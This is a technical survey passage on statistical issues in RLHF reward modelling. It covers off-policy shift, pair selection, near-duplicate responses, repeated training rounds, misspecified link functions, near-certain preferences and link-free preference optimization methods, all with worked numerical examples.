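In the standard procedure, annotators compare responses from an early version of the language model. Training then changes the language model, but the reward model stays fitted to the early responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited data, the best reward model for the early responses is generally not the best one for the later ones. The paper assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model but that the reward network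 cannot represent their true reward exactly. So a limited reward network, and not only a wrong model of human choice, can make the result depend on which pairs are compared.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation in which an action is a point in the plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward network has only four hidden units. The network was accurate on actions from the initial policy. As the policy moved away, the network became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then declined.

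Developers can also choose pairs to get more information from each label. This active selection often favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. In the example, such a rule would skip B–C pairs, which people decide the same way nine times out of ten. The scores would then approach the last row of the table, where B leads C by only 0.44 and the predicted chance that B wins is 61 percent. If the rule used those scores, it would now select B–C again as an uncertain pair. The final scores therefore depend on the selection rule as well as on people's preferences.

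Active selection also makes the two responses in a pair depend on each other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this can matter in the worst case. Each user in their model follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, so the population generally does not follow one. They measure the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. When the two responses are drawn independently, this ratio for RLHF can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility. When the responses depend on each other, the ratio can be arbitrarily large even if this sharpness is fixed. Both results describe the worst possible population, so typical losses may be much smaller.

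Filtering out pairs without regard to the answers changes only the pairs' weights, but filtering based on the answers also changes the choice probabilities in the data. For example, suppose B beats C 90 percent of the time. If developers discard half of the records in which C wins because these look like mistakes, B's apparent win rate rises to about 95 percent. Such a filter can bias the scores even when people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

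### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call two responses approximate clones if they are close in an embedding (text represented as a list of numbers) and every annotator values them almost equally. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response changes the existing scores by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the copy almost the same score as the original. The definition assumes that the data reflect the true choice probabilities for every pair.

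Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, can change which option it ranks first when a copy of another option is added. Their counterexample has three groups of annotators, who together prefer a to b 64 percent of the time, b to c 64 percent, and c to a 55 percent. When every pair is compared equally often, a gets the highest score. Adding an exact copy of c puts b first, because comparisons with c now count twice, and b usually wins them while a usually loses.

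Clones can also change the ranking when preferences are not cyclic. In the example with 60, 90 and 70 percent, adding a copy of C breaks the tie between A and B, putting B ahead by 0.24. The copy also changes the equal-weight scores of Frauen and colleagues, because it adds new pairs. B's lead on those scores rises from 0.18 to 0.47.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting responses by how distinctive they are. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The weighted fit minimises

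$$-\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large scores. A copy mostly takes weight from its original. For instance, if the space is a square and the data contain responses at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response near the third corner changes the first two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its near copy share the remaining 0.42.

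Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards vary smoothly across the embedding. They also show that it approximates the standard fit on a dataset containing every possible response. The scores therefore depend less on how often a language model produces an answer and more on the embedding and on what counts as a possible response. The weighted fit still uses a misspecified Bradley–Terry model.

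Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on text by having GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. They used the same model to simulate annotators from three groups with different tastes. In a second dataset, they added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is a near copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and they averaged results over 20 training runs. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second, although the annotators' tastes had not changed. With the weighted loss, the average reward for each topic stayed roughly the same. They designed this case to show the problem, so it does not indicate how often near copies change rankings in real datasets.

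### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, collecting new comparisons of responses from the latest policy, so each round changes which pairs are compared in the next. In the three-option example, suppose a policy initially produces A, B and C 10, 10 and 80 percent of the time. The first fit puts B ahead of A by 0.81. Training with the initial policy as the reference and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.5 raises B's share to 72 percent and leaves A and C with 14 percent each. C now makes up less than a third of the responses, so the next fit puts A ahead of B by 0.25. Training on that fit with the same reference makes A the most common response, at 58 percent, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

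Chen and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of IPO. Let $\lambda$ now be the share of responses for comparison that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that developers replace every round. For three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, a policy that starts near equal shares oscillates and never settles if

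$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

This happens when $\beta$ is below 0.14, if people pick the better response in each pair 75 percent of the time, the reference is fixed, and all responses come from the current policy.

With strongly transitive preferences, the policy instead tends to concentrate on the top response. If developers replace the reference every round, the policy approaches one that always gives that response. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close if the penalty is weak. Chen and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

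The researchers tested these predictions in simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses, they picked one attribute at random and turned the difference in ratings into a choice probability. This produced 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive sets. Over 3,000 rounds, a higher $\alpha$, a weaker penalty and more responses from the current policy each increased the average oscillation for the sets with cycles and made policies less varied for the strongly transitive sets. Picking attributes at random can create cycles, so the counts do not measure how often people's preferences contain them.

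### Reweighting and fresh comparisons

If developers know how likely the old and new policies are to produce each response, they can correct for the change without collecting new labels. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each comparison by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

With unlimited data, the weighted fit equals the fit that comparisons from the new policy would give. In the example, suppose the old policy produced A, B and C 10, 10 and 80 percent of the time, and the new one produces them 45, 45 and 10 percent of the time. Reweighting the old data changes the result from B leading by 0.81 to A leading by 0.29. But the comparisons between A and B, which make up only about 6 percent of the comparisons between different options, then carry 69 percent of the weight, so the estimate is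 much noisier. Reweighting also cannot supply information about responses that the old policy never produced.

The noise is worse for long texts because their probabilities can differ enormously between policies. Ackermann and colleagues reduced it by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into 1.014. This makes the correction approximate. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and also changed the reference policy in the KL penalty to the latest policy.

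The method was tested on summarization with a one-billion-parameter language model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Summaries from standard training beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time. The win rate rose to 71.4 percent with one corrected reward model and to 73.6 percent with two in succession. Much of the gain came from changing the reference policy. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6 percent, the new reference policy with the original reward model reached 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. These figures measure the trained policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the reward model changed.

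Fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses avoid the extra noise and can cover responses that were missing before, but they cost more to collect. They also leave the model misspecified. When A leads by 0.29 in the example, the fit still predicts that B beats C 78 percent of the time, but the true rate is 90 percent. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the choice directly can avoid this compromise.

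Better sampling can sometimes correct the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that if a majority prefers one response to each of the others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that response first. Drawing it most of the time is enough, since every other response then loses most of its comparisons. But no single sampling distribution works for all preferences, and for some preferences with a consistent majority order, no sampling distribution gets the whole order right. Both limits also apply to a Bradley–Terry fit with independent draws, because it produces the same ranking as IPO.

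## Does it matter if human noise is not logistic?

People's choices can follow a single reward and still violate the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a logistic link function. Suppose each option $i$ has a true reward $u_i$, and people pick $i$ over $j$ with probability $G(u_i-u_j)$, where the link function $G$ is the same for everyone and strictly increasing. $G$ is also symmetric, meaning that $G(z)+G(-z)=1$, because people always pick one of the two options.

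Assuming the wrong link is a milder error than the one in the earlier example, where no link can produce the margins of 60, 90 and 70 percent. A wrong link distorts the spacing of the fitted scores unless it differs from the true link only in scale. It can also change their order, depending on which pairs annotators compare.

### One pair at a time

A Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair estimates the difference in reward as the log-odds of the true choice probability. If the true difference is $d$, the estimate is

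$$T(d) = \log\frac{G(d)}{1-G(d)}.$$

A wrong temperature is the simplest case. If the true link is $\sigma(d/\tau)$ and the analyst assumes a temperature of 1, then $T(d)=d/\tau$. This scales every difference by the same factor, so the ranking and relative spacing are correct. The trained policy still changes if the KL penalty strength $\beta$ stays fixed. In the example with scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, a true temperature of 2 would halve the fitted scores and change the optimal policy's shares from 55, 33 and 12 percent to 44, 35 and 21 percent. Dividing $\beta$ by $\tau$ would undo the error exactly.

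The temperature also absorbs the effect of anything annotators respond to that the reward model cannot represent. In *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, Cramer (2005) simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended equally on two unrelated features and on logistic noise. With both features in the model, logistic regression correctly estimated each weight as 1. With one feature removed, the weight on the other fell to 0.66. Most of this drop occurs because the missing feature becomes part of the noise and doubles its variance, which by itself would shrink the weight to about 0.7. Cramer attributes the rest to the changed shape of the noise.

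Changing the shape of the noise affects large differences more than small ones. In the table below, the noise in each row is scaled so that a true difference of 1 gives the better option a 73 percent chance of being chosen, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Any departure from the first row is therefore due to shape alone.

| Noise | True difference 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
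| Normal | 1.00 | 2.10 | 3.40 | 4.97 |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| Logistic, with a tenth of answers random | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.46 | 2.76 |

With normal noise, the chance that the worse option wins falls so fast that the log-odds eventually grow with the square of the difference, so the fit exaggerates large differences. Heavy-tailed noise makes the fit understate large differences, because occasional large errors let a much worse option win fairly often. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case in which the log-odds grow only with the logarithm of the difference. Careless answers also limit the estimates. If a tenth of answers are random, the fitted difference for a single pair cannot exceed $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$.

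These distortions can change which policy looks better. Suppose annotators compare responses only with one reference response whose reward is 0, and the noise is normal, as in the table. A policy that always gives a response with a true reward of 2.1 gets a fitted average of 2.22. A policy that gives a response worth 4 half the time and the reference response otherwise has a lower true average, 2, but a higher fitted average, 2.49. Normal noise favours policies that risk a bad response for the chance of a very good one, while heavy tails and careless answers favour policies whose responses vary less in quality.

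Correcting for carelessness helps only if the assumed rate is about right. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model without lapses, a fit with Christiano and colleagues' 10 percent correction estimates a true reward difference of 2.5 as 3.52. For a true difference of 3, it gives no finite estimate, because annotators pick the better option more than 95 percent of the time and the corrected model only allows probabilities below 95 percent.

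For typical data, assuming the wrong noise shape has little effect on average predictions. Cramer also replaced the logistic noise with other kinds of the same variance, keeping both features in the model. The estimated weight was 0.96 with normal noise, 1.03 with a moderately heavy-tailed distribution, and 0.84 with noise that took only two values. The average effect of a feature on the predicted probability stayed between 0.121 and 0.130 throughout. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports similar robustness for a method that infers a probability distribution from simulated choices. On three two-dimensional test problems, its results were fairly accurate even when the true noise differed in shape or scale from the assumed noise.

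### When the ranking survives

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, any strictly increasing symmetric link leaves the ranking intact. The proof uses the earlier result that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks options by their Borda scores, however people choose. With $n$ options, the Borda score of option $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} G(u_i-u_j).$$

Suppose $u_i > u_k$. Against any other option $j$, $i$ wins more often than $k$ does, because $u_i-u_j$ is larger than $u_k-u_j$ and $G$ is increasing. When $i$ and $k$ are compared with each other, $i$ wins more than half the time. Each term in $b_i$ is therefore larger than the corresponding term in $b_k$, so $b_i > b_k$ and the fit gives $i$ the higher score. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of $G$, so it covers normal noise, heavy tails and a constant rate of careless answers.

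The same reasoning works when some responses are more common than others, provided annotators see pairs of independent draws. The fit then ranks responses by their chance of beating a random draw, and this chance also rises with the true reward. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) proves that, with enough data, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options optimally under "low noise", an assumption weaker than the Bradley–Terry model.

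With only three options, a wrong link cannot reverse the ranking, even if some pairs are rare or missing, as long as the comparisons connect all three. Suppose A is better than C but the fit puts A level with C or below it. The fit then predicts too few wins for A over C and too many for C over A. Each option's predicted win total must match its observed total, so the fit must also predict too many wins for A over B and too few for C over B. But people pick A over B more often than C over B, so these predictions would put A above C, which contradicts the assumption.

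### Four options and three pairs

With four options, the learned ranking can be wrong. Let the true rewards of A, B, C and D be 3, 2.9, 1 and 0, and let the difference in noise follow a standard normal distribution, so that $G=\Phi$. Annotators compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D.

| Pair | True difference | People pick the first | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 2.0 | 97.7% | 3.76 |
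| C against D | 1.0 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| B against D | 2.9 | 99.8% | 6.28 |
| A against B (never compared) | 0.1 | 54.0% | −0.85 |

The three compared pairs form a chain, so the scores can match all three percentages exactly. A's lead over D is then 3.76 + 1.67 = 5.43, and B's is 6.28. The fit puts A 0.85 below B and gives A a 30 percent chance of beating B, although A is slightly better. The logistic link exaggerates one difference of 2.9 more than it does two smaller differences that add to 3. As in the earlier example with a missing pair, held-out comparisons of the same pairs would reveal no error.

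Heavy tails produce the opposite mistake. If the difference in noise follows a standard Cauchy distribution and B's true reward is 3.1, the fit puts A 0.65 above B, although B is better by 0.1. This happens because, in the fit, several small steps add up to more than a single large step of about the same total size.

Comparing all six pairs equally often corrects the order, as the proof requires, and puts A ahead of B by 0.16. The scores for A, B, C and D are then about 5.5, 5.4, 1.7 and 0. B's lead over C is 2.1 times C's lead over D, whereas the true ratio is 1.9.

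Far fewer extra comparisons would also suffice. If annotators compare A with B once for every 19 comparisons of each other pair, the fit puts A marginally ahead. Fitting the new data lowers the predicted chance that B beats D from 99.8 to 99.6 percent, which barely reduces the likelihood but takes about 0.7 off B's lead over D. The reversal therefore occurs only if annotators almost never compare the pair in question and the differences are large enough for the links to diverge.

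A wrong link can also make training worse. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) compares several reinforcement learning methods on simulated preferences whose true link is linear. Most methods that assumed a logistic link, including the standard approach of fitting a reward model first, performed markedly worse than when the link was logistic. Changing the link also changes how noisy the choices are, which could explain part of the drop. But the paper's own method, which does not need to know the link, performed about as well under both links. Other methods estimate the link together with the scores, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes.

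### Rewards that are linear in features

So far every option has had its own score. Economists and statisticians have studied the case where the reward is instead a weighted sum of known features. If $z$ is the difference between two responses' features and $w$ is the vector of true weights, people pick the first response with probability $G(w\cdot z)$. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is then logistic regression on $z$.

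Under certain conditions, the fitted weights converge to $c\,w$ for some positive number $c$, whatever the link. Their direction is then right but their scale is wrong, as it would be with a wrong temperature. They still rank all responses correctly, including pairs that annotators never compared, and preserve the ratios between reward differences.

Paul Ruud gave conditions for this result in 1983. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended it to a broad class of regression methods and to any true link. The crucial condition on the features is that, among pairs with the same true reward difference $v=w\cdot z$, the average of $z$ must be a linear function of $v$. This holds if $z$ has an elliptical distribution, meaning one whose density is constant on ellipses around the centre, such as the multivariate normal.

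The condition works by reducing many equations to one. With unlimited data, the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(\hat w\cdot z)-G(w\cdot z))\,z\big]=0.$$

Try $\hat w = c\,w$. The difference between the two probabilities then depends on $z$ only through $v$, so one can replace $z$ by its average among pairs with that value of $v$. The order of the two responses in a record is arbitrary, so $z$ averages to zero overall and the linear function has no constant term. The replacement is therefore a fixed vector times $v$, and all the equations hold if

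$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(cv)-G(v))\,v\big]=0.$$

At $c=0$ the left side is negative, because $G(v)-\tfrac12$ has the same sign as $v$. As $c$ grows, $\sigma(cv)$ approaches 1 for positive $v$ and 0 for negative $v$, and the left side becomes positive, so some positive $c$ solves the equation. Since the logistic loss is convex, no other weights give a lower loss.

A negative $c$ would reverse every preference, and proving that a positive $c$ exists took decades. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2025) reports that Ruud assumed a suitable $c$ exists, and that Li and Duan added a condition that guarantees it exists but not that it is positive. The paper proves that a positive $c$ exists under essentially Ruud's conditions, even if the noise depends on the features, as long as it does so only through the true reward. The size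 of $c$ depends on both links and on the spread of the comparisons. For normally distributed features, *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives it explicitly.

The linearity condition is easy to violate. Suppose the reward has two features with true weights of 1 and 3, and the noise is standard normal. In half of the pairs, the responses differ only by one unit of the first feature, and in the other half, only by one unit of the second. Fitting a logistic model gives weights of 1.67 and 6.61, a ratio of about four instead of three. The fitted reward therefore rises when a response gives up 3.5 units of the first feature for one unit of the second, although this trade lowers the true reward by 0.5.

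Training a neural reward model does not ensure that its features are elliptically distributed. Some properties of text, such as a refusal or a block of code, are either present or absent, and others, such as length, are strongly skewed. The way developers choose pairs also shapes the distribution of $z$. The classical results also take the features as given and assume that the true reward is linear in them. A network learns its features while fitting the wrong link, so the features may absorb some of the error.

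Economists doubted the condition even for ordinary data. Cramer quotes Ruud's own remark that it is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". One remedy is to reweight the observations so that the features look normally distributed, but this requires estimating their joint density, which is hard for the thousands of features in a language model. When the condition fails only slightly, the error may be small. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) derives a limit on the error for least squares, but not for logistic regression.

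Statistical corrections for misspecification do not remove this error. Analysts sometimes report Huber–White standard errors, which remain valid under some kinds of misspecification. *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) finds little justification for them in choice models, because the estimate itself usually converges to the wrong value.

### Choices that are almost certain

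The link functions disagree most about pairs that people nearly always decide the same way. Even when the link is correct, a small error in the choice probability $p$ for these pairs causes a large error in the inferred reward difference. The slope of the log-odds with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p = 0.5$, 101 at 0.99 and 1,001 at 0.999. Moving $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the inferred difference, while an equal change from 0.5 to 0.509 adds 0.04.

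Small imperfections in the data can therefore have large effects when one response has a large lead. If the better response would win 99.9 percent of careful comparisons and one percent of answers are random, its estimated lead drops from 6.9 to 5.1. The same share of random answers lowers a lead of 1.10 only to 1.09. If the worse response wins three of 1,000 comparisons by chance instead of one, the estimate drops from 6.9 to 5.8.

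Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how such errors spread to pairs that annotators never compare. If the data cover $i$ against $k$ and $k$ against $j$, the Bradley–Terry model implies

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(1-p_{ik})(1-p_{kj})}{p_{ik}\,p_{kj}}}.$$

Suppose $k$ beats $j$ 2 percent of the time. If $i$ beats $k$ 98.01 percent of the time, the implied chance that $i$ beats $j$ is about 50 percent. If $i$ beats $k$ 99.99 percent of the time, it is 99.5 percent. Two models that agree to within two percentage points on every pair in the data can therefore differ by almost 50 points on another pair.

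Xu and Kankanhalli prove that for any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link that runs from 0 to 1, not just the logistic one, the probability $p_{ij}$ implied by the observed $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ can change arbitrarily fast in response to a change in either one. But such extreme sensitivity occurs only in small regions. By their formula for the Bradley–Terry model, $p_{ij}$ changes more than twice as fast as $p_{ik}$ in about 7 percent of all combinations of $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3 percent.

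They tested the prediction on language models by generating artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one version, the data preferred dogs to cats 99 percent of the time, the preference for cats over birds varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 points, and no examples compared dogs with birds. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds, then asked it 200 times which animal it preferred. They repeated this for all six orders of the animals.

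The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 100 percent after comparatively small changes in the data. Another model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, behaved similarly. When the fixed preference was 50 percent instead of 99, the learned preferences changed more gradually. This broadly fits the theory, but some of the sharp changes occurred where the formula predicts none. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the models' existing biases and optimisation difficulties caused these. The test was also coarse, because under the Bradley–Terry model the preference for dogs over birds should rise from 0 to 84 percent within the first step.

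Near-certain predictions are common in some reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two models on 8,552 human-labelled pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward assigned a probability of at least 99 percent to the response people preferred in 21 percent of the pairs. A smaller model based on DeBERTa did so in only 2 percent. These probabilities reflect the difference between a model's scores for the two responses, not how often people agree. The Nemotron model also assigned the preferred response a probability below 5 percent in 14 percent of the pairs, so many of its confident predictions contradicted the labels.

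In one example, a user asks for a poison that makes someone ill, and the assistant asks why the user wants to know. Xu and Kankanhalli added a sentence in which the assistant hesitates to answer. The Nemotron model's predicted chance that this reply beats a harmful answer fell only from 99.9 to 98.2 percent. Against a shorter harmful answer, which the model scored much higher than the first, the chance fell from 95 to 44 percent. The model scores each response separately, so both changes reflect the same drop of about 3.3 in the reply's score, which has little effect on the predicted chance when that chance starts near 100 percent.

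Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken strong preferences in the data. They also suggest asking people to rank three or more options and modeling the rankings with Plackett–Luce, which extends the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive by their measure. But a Plackett–Luce model with the same scores implies the same probability for each pair, so any benefit for pairwise predictions would have to come from the extra data in the rankings.

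## Can a method learn without knowing the link function?

Some methods still assume that every option has one true reward but do not assume a particular link function. They require only that people become more likely to pick an option as its reward increases relative to the alternative's. This avoids the distortions caused by a wrong link, but the method must either estimate both the link and the reward from the same choices or use only information that does not depend on the link.

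Econometricians call this a single-index model, because everything about a pair that affects the choice enters through one number, the index, which here is the difference in reward. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) builds on economists' work on yes-or-no decisions. Charles Manski proposed an estimator in 1975 that assumes very little about the noise. Stephen Cosslett showed in 1983 how to estimate the link along with the reward, and Roger Klein and Richard Spady developed the first statistically efficient method in 1993. Economists in this field mostly want to estimate a few weights, such as how much a traveller minds an extra minute of waiting. Kallus instead wants to find a good policy, which can be a whole language model.

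### What comparisons can determine

Comparisons still cannot determine the scale of the reward, because a change in the unknown link can offset any rescaling. With only two responses, we can learn from the choices which one is better but not by how much.

A third response makes it possible to learn the link's shape. Suppose people pick A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. Whatever the link, the two differences in reward must then be equal, so the difference between A and C is twice as large as either. How often people pick A over C therefore shows how the choice probability changes when the difference in reward doubles. They would pick A 98.8 percent of the time under a logistic link, 99.5 percent under normal noise and 94.9 percent under the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

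Kallus generalises this argument. Suppose a candidate reward fits the choices as well as the true one, and let $m$ be the increasing function that turns the candidate's differences into the true differences. Differences add up along a chain of three responses under both rewards, so

$$m(u+v) = m(u)+m(v).$$

If this holds for every difference $u$ in the candidate's range and every small $v$, then $m$ must be a straight line through zero. The candidate is then correct up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The comparisons must supply such triples, with all three pairs possible in the data.

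The earlier example with four options and three compared pairs fails this condition. A normal link fits the three percentages exactly with A ahead of B, and a logistic link fits them exactly with B ahead of A, so no method can determine from these percentages which link is right.

### Why a policy implies an index

Kallus looks for the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the highest expected reward while its average KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed budget. Provided the budget is tight enough to matter, $\pi^*$ has the same form as the optimum of the penalised objective, with the budget now determining $\beta$. The index of a policy is the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, as in DPO, divided by $\beta$. For the best policy, it equals the true difference in reward divided by $\beta$. If $G$ is the true link, people therefore pick $y$ over $y'$ with probability

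$$G\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = G(\beta\, t^*) = \Psi(t^*),$$

where $t^*$ is the index of the best policy and $\Psi$ is an unknown increasing function that absorbs $\beta$. Suppose the developer's class of policies contains $\pi^*$, a condition called realizability. Some policy in the class, together with some increasing $\Psi$, then describes the choices exactly, so the data follow a single-index model. DPO searches over the same kind of policies but fixes $\Psi$ in advance as a logistic function.

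The unit of reward can remain unknown here because the KL budget sets the scale. After training, the developer adjusts $\beta$ until the policy uses up the budget, which requires prompts but no further labels. In the example with scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference policy, a budget of 0.146 gives shares of 55, 33 and 12 percent. Halving all the scores gives the same shares, because the adjustment also halves $\beta$.

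Kallus proves that the error in the final policy is at most a constant times the error in the index, measured after the best shift and rescaling. This requires coverage, meaning that any pair of responses that two independent draws from the reference policy could produce must also appear in the data, and not too much less often than in such draws. Drawing both responses from the reference policy satisfies this condition. The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant for long texts, where each response is extremely unlikely.

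### Three ways to fit the policy

Kallus proposes three learning methods. One of them, profiling (PSPO), follows Cosslett. For each candidate policy, it sorts the pairs by their index, fits the increasing link that makes the choices most probable, and scores the policy by the resulting likelihood. With enough data, the best-scoring policy converges to the right one, but Kallus gives no rate. Profiling is also hard to optimise, because a small change in the policy can reorder the pairs and abruptly change the fitted link.

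Orthogonalisation (OSPO), which follows Klein and Spady, uses a local average instead of searching over links. It estimates each pair's probability of a win by averaging the outcomes of other pairs with a similar index, then puts this estimate into the likelihood. The name refers to a mathematical property that lets small errors in the estimated link affect the bound on policy error only through products of two small quantities. If the link is smooth enough, not knowing it has no first-order effect on how fast the policy improves with more data.

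The estimated curve does not have to be increasing, so this method cannot distinguish the right index from its negative and could return a policy that favours the worst responses. To prevent this, Kallus then checks whether a higher index goes with more wins, and reverses the sign if it does not.

The ranking method (RSPO) avoids estimating the link. It compares two records at a time, one in which the response listed first won and one in which it lost, and looks for a policy that gives the first record a higher index. An increasing link preserves the order of the indices, so the criterion is the same for every such link. But each comparison counts only as right or wrong, so the criterion provides no useful gradient for training. The practical version uses a logistic loss instead, which loses some of the robustness.

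For simple policy classes, Kallus's bounds on the error of the orthogonalised and ranking methods both shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons. For one richer class, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for orthogonalisation and $n^{-1/12}$ for ranking, so halving it requires 16 times as much data with orthogonalisation and 4,096 times as much with ranking. These are upper bounds, so actual errors may fall faster.

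### Tests against DPO

In Kallus's simulation, a small neural network chose among ten actions, and simulated annotators made 1,000 comparisons. The probability of picking an option whose reward was higher by $u$ was

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big).$$

With $s=0$ the link is logistic, and annotators pick an option that is better by 1 in 98 percent of comparisons. With $s=1.5$, the largest value tested, they do so in only 56 percent, which is close to chance, but they pick an option that is better by 2 in 94 percent.

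Kallus ran the simulation 1,000 times and compared policies at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods performed well when the link was logistic. DPO and the ranking method with its logistic loss got worse as $s$ grew, although small departures from the logistic link affected the ranking method less. Profiling performed less well overall, but its performance dropped little when the link changed.

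The language model experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that Kallus first fine-tuned on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and a larger reward model scored them. A link from the same family as in the simulation, but with gentler slopes, then turned the score differences into choices. Kallus presents both experiments as proofs of concept that illustrate the predicted robustness. The language model experiment was small, with 25 training updates covering 400 comparisons and an evaluation on 64 of the same prompts. To stabilise training, Kallus also mixed a 5 percent logistic component into the links estimated by profiling and orthogonalisation, so both methods still relied partly on the usual logistic assumption.

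### Alternating between the link and the scores

Profiling has a simpler version when each option has its own score. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* starts with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, then alternates between fitting the link and updating the scores. With the scores held fixed, it fits the best increasing link by isotonic regression, which sorts the pairs by difference in score and averages neighbouring win rates wherever they are out of order. For example, if the observed rates in order of increasing difference are 60, 75, 70 and 90 percent, and all have equal weight, the fitted rates are 60, 72.5, 72.5 and 90 percent. The method then holds this link fixed and updates the scores.

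No step increases the error on the training data, but the result may not be the best possible fit. Updating scores under an estimated link can get stuck in one of many suboptimal local minima, which a Bradley–Terry fit does not have. Running too many rounds overfits, so the paper chooses the number of rounds by cross-validation. Because the fitted link can have flat stretches, the method may predict an even chance for two options with different scores. The paper therefore ranks options by their average predicted win rate instead of their score.

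In simulations with 25 to 400 players and heavy-tailed noise, the method usually improved both the predicted win rates and the ranking, and updating the link only once often worked best. Some of the gain was unrelated to the link being wrong, because the ordinary fit produced extreme scores when matches were few, and flattening the link corrected them. Only the gains with many players and many matches per pair seem to come from correcting the wrong link. The method also improved most rankings of players or teams based on real football, baseball and tennis results.

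Sports and model leaderboards suit this approach because the same competitors appear many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that 130 language models on Chatbot Arena took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so estimating the link function depends on how well the network relates different responses to each other.

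### Improving a policy by majority vote

*Sign-SZPO* updates a policy directly from comparisons, without learning a link function or a reward. It adds a small random change $v$ to the policy's parameters, then runs the old and new policies several times and collects a judgment each time of which behaved better. If the new policy wins the majority, the method moves the parameters along $v$; if it loses, the method moves them in the opposite direction. For a small change, the difference in expected reward is approximately proportional to how far $v$ points along the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. The sign of that difference is therefore enough to increase expected reward on average.

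However, the majority vote can favor the policy with the lower average reward. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 4 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The risky policy has the higher average, 1.2, but loses about 70 percent of comparisons between single episodes if judges rarely make mistakes. To address this, the paper's theory assumes that judges compare batches of episodes by their average reward, though the paper acknowledges that people may not be able to do this accurately for large batches.

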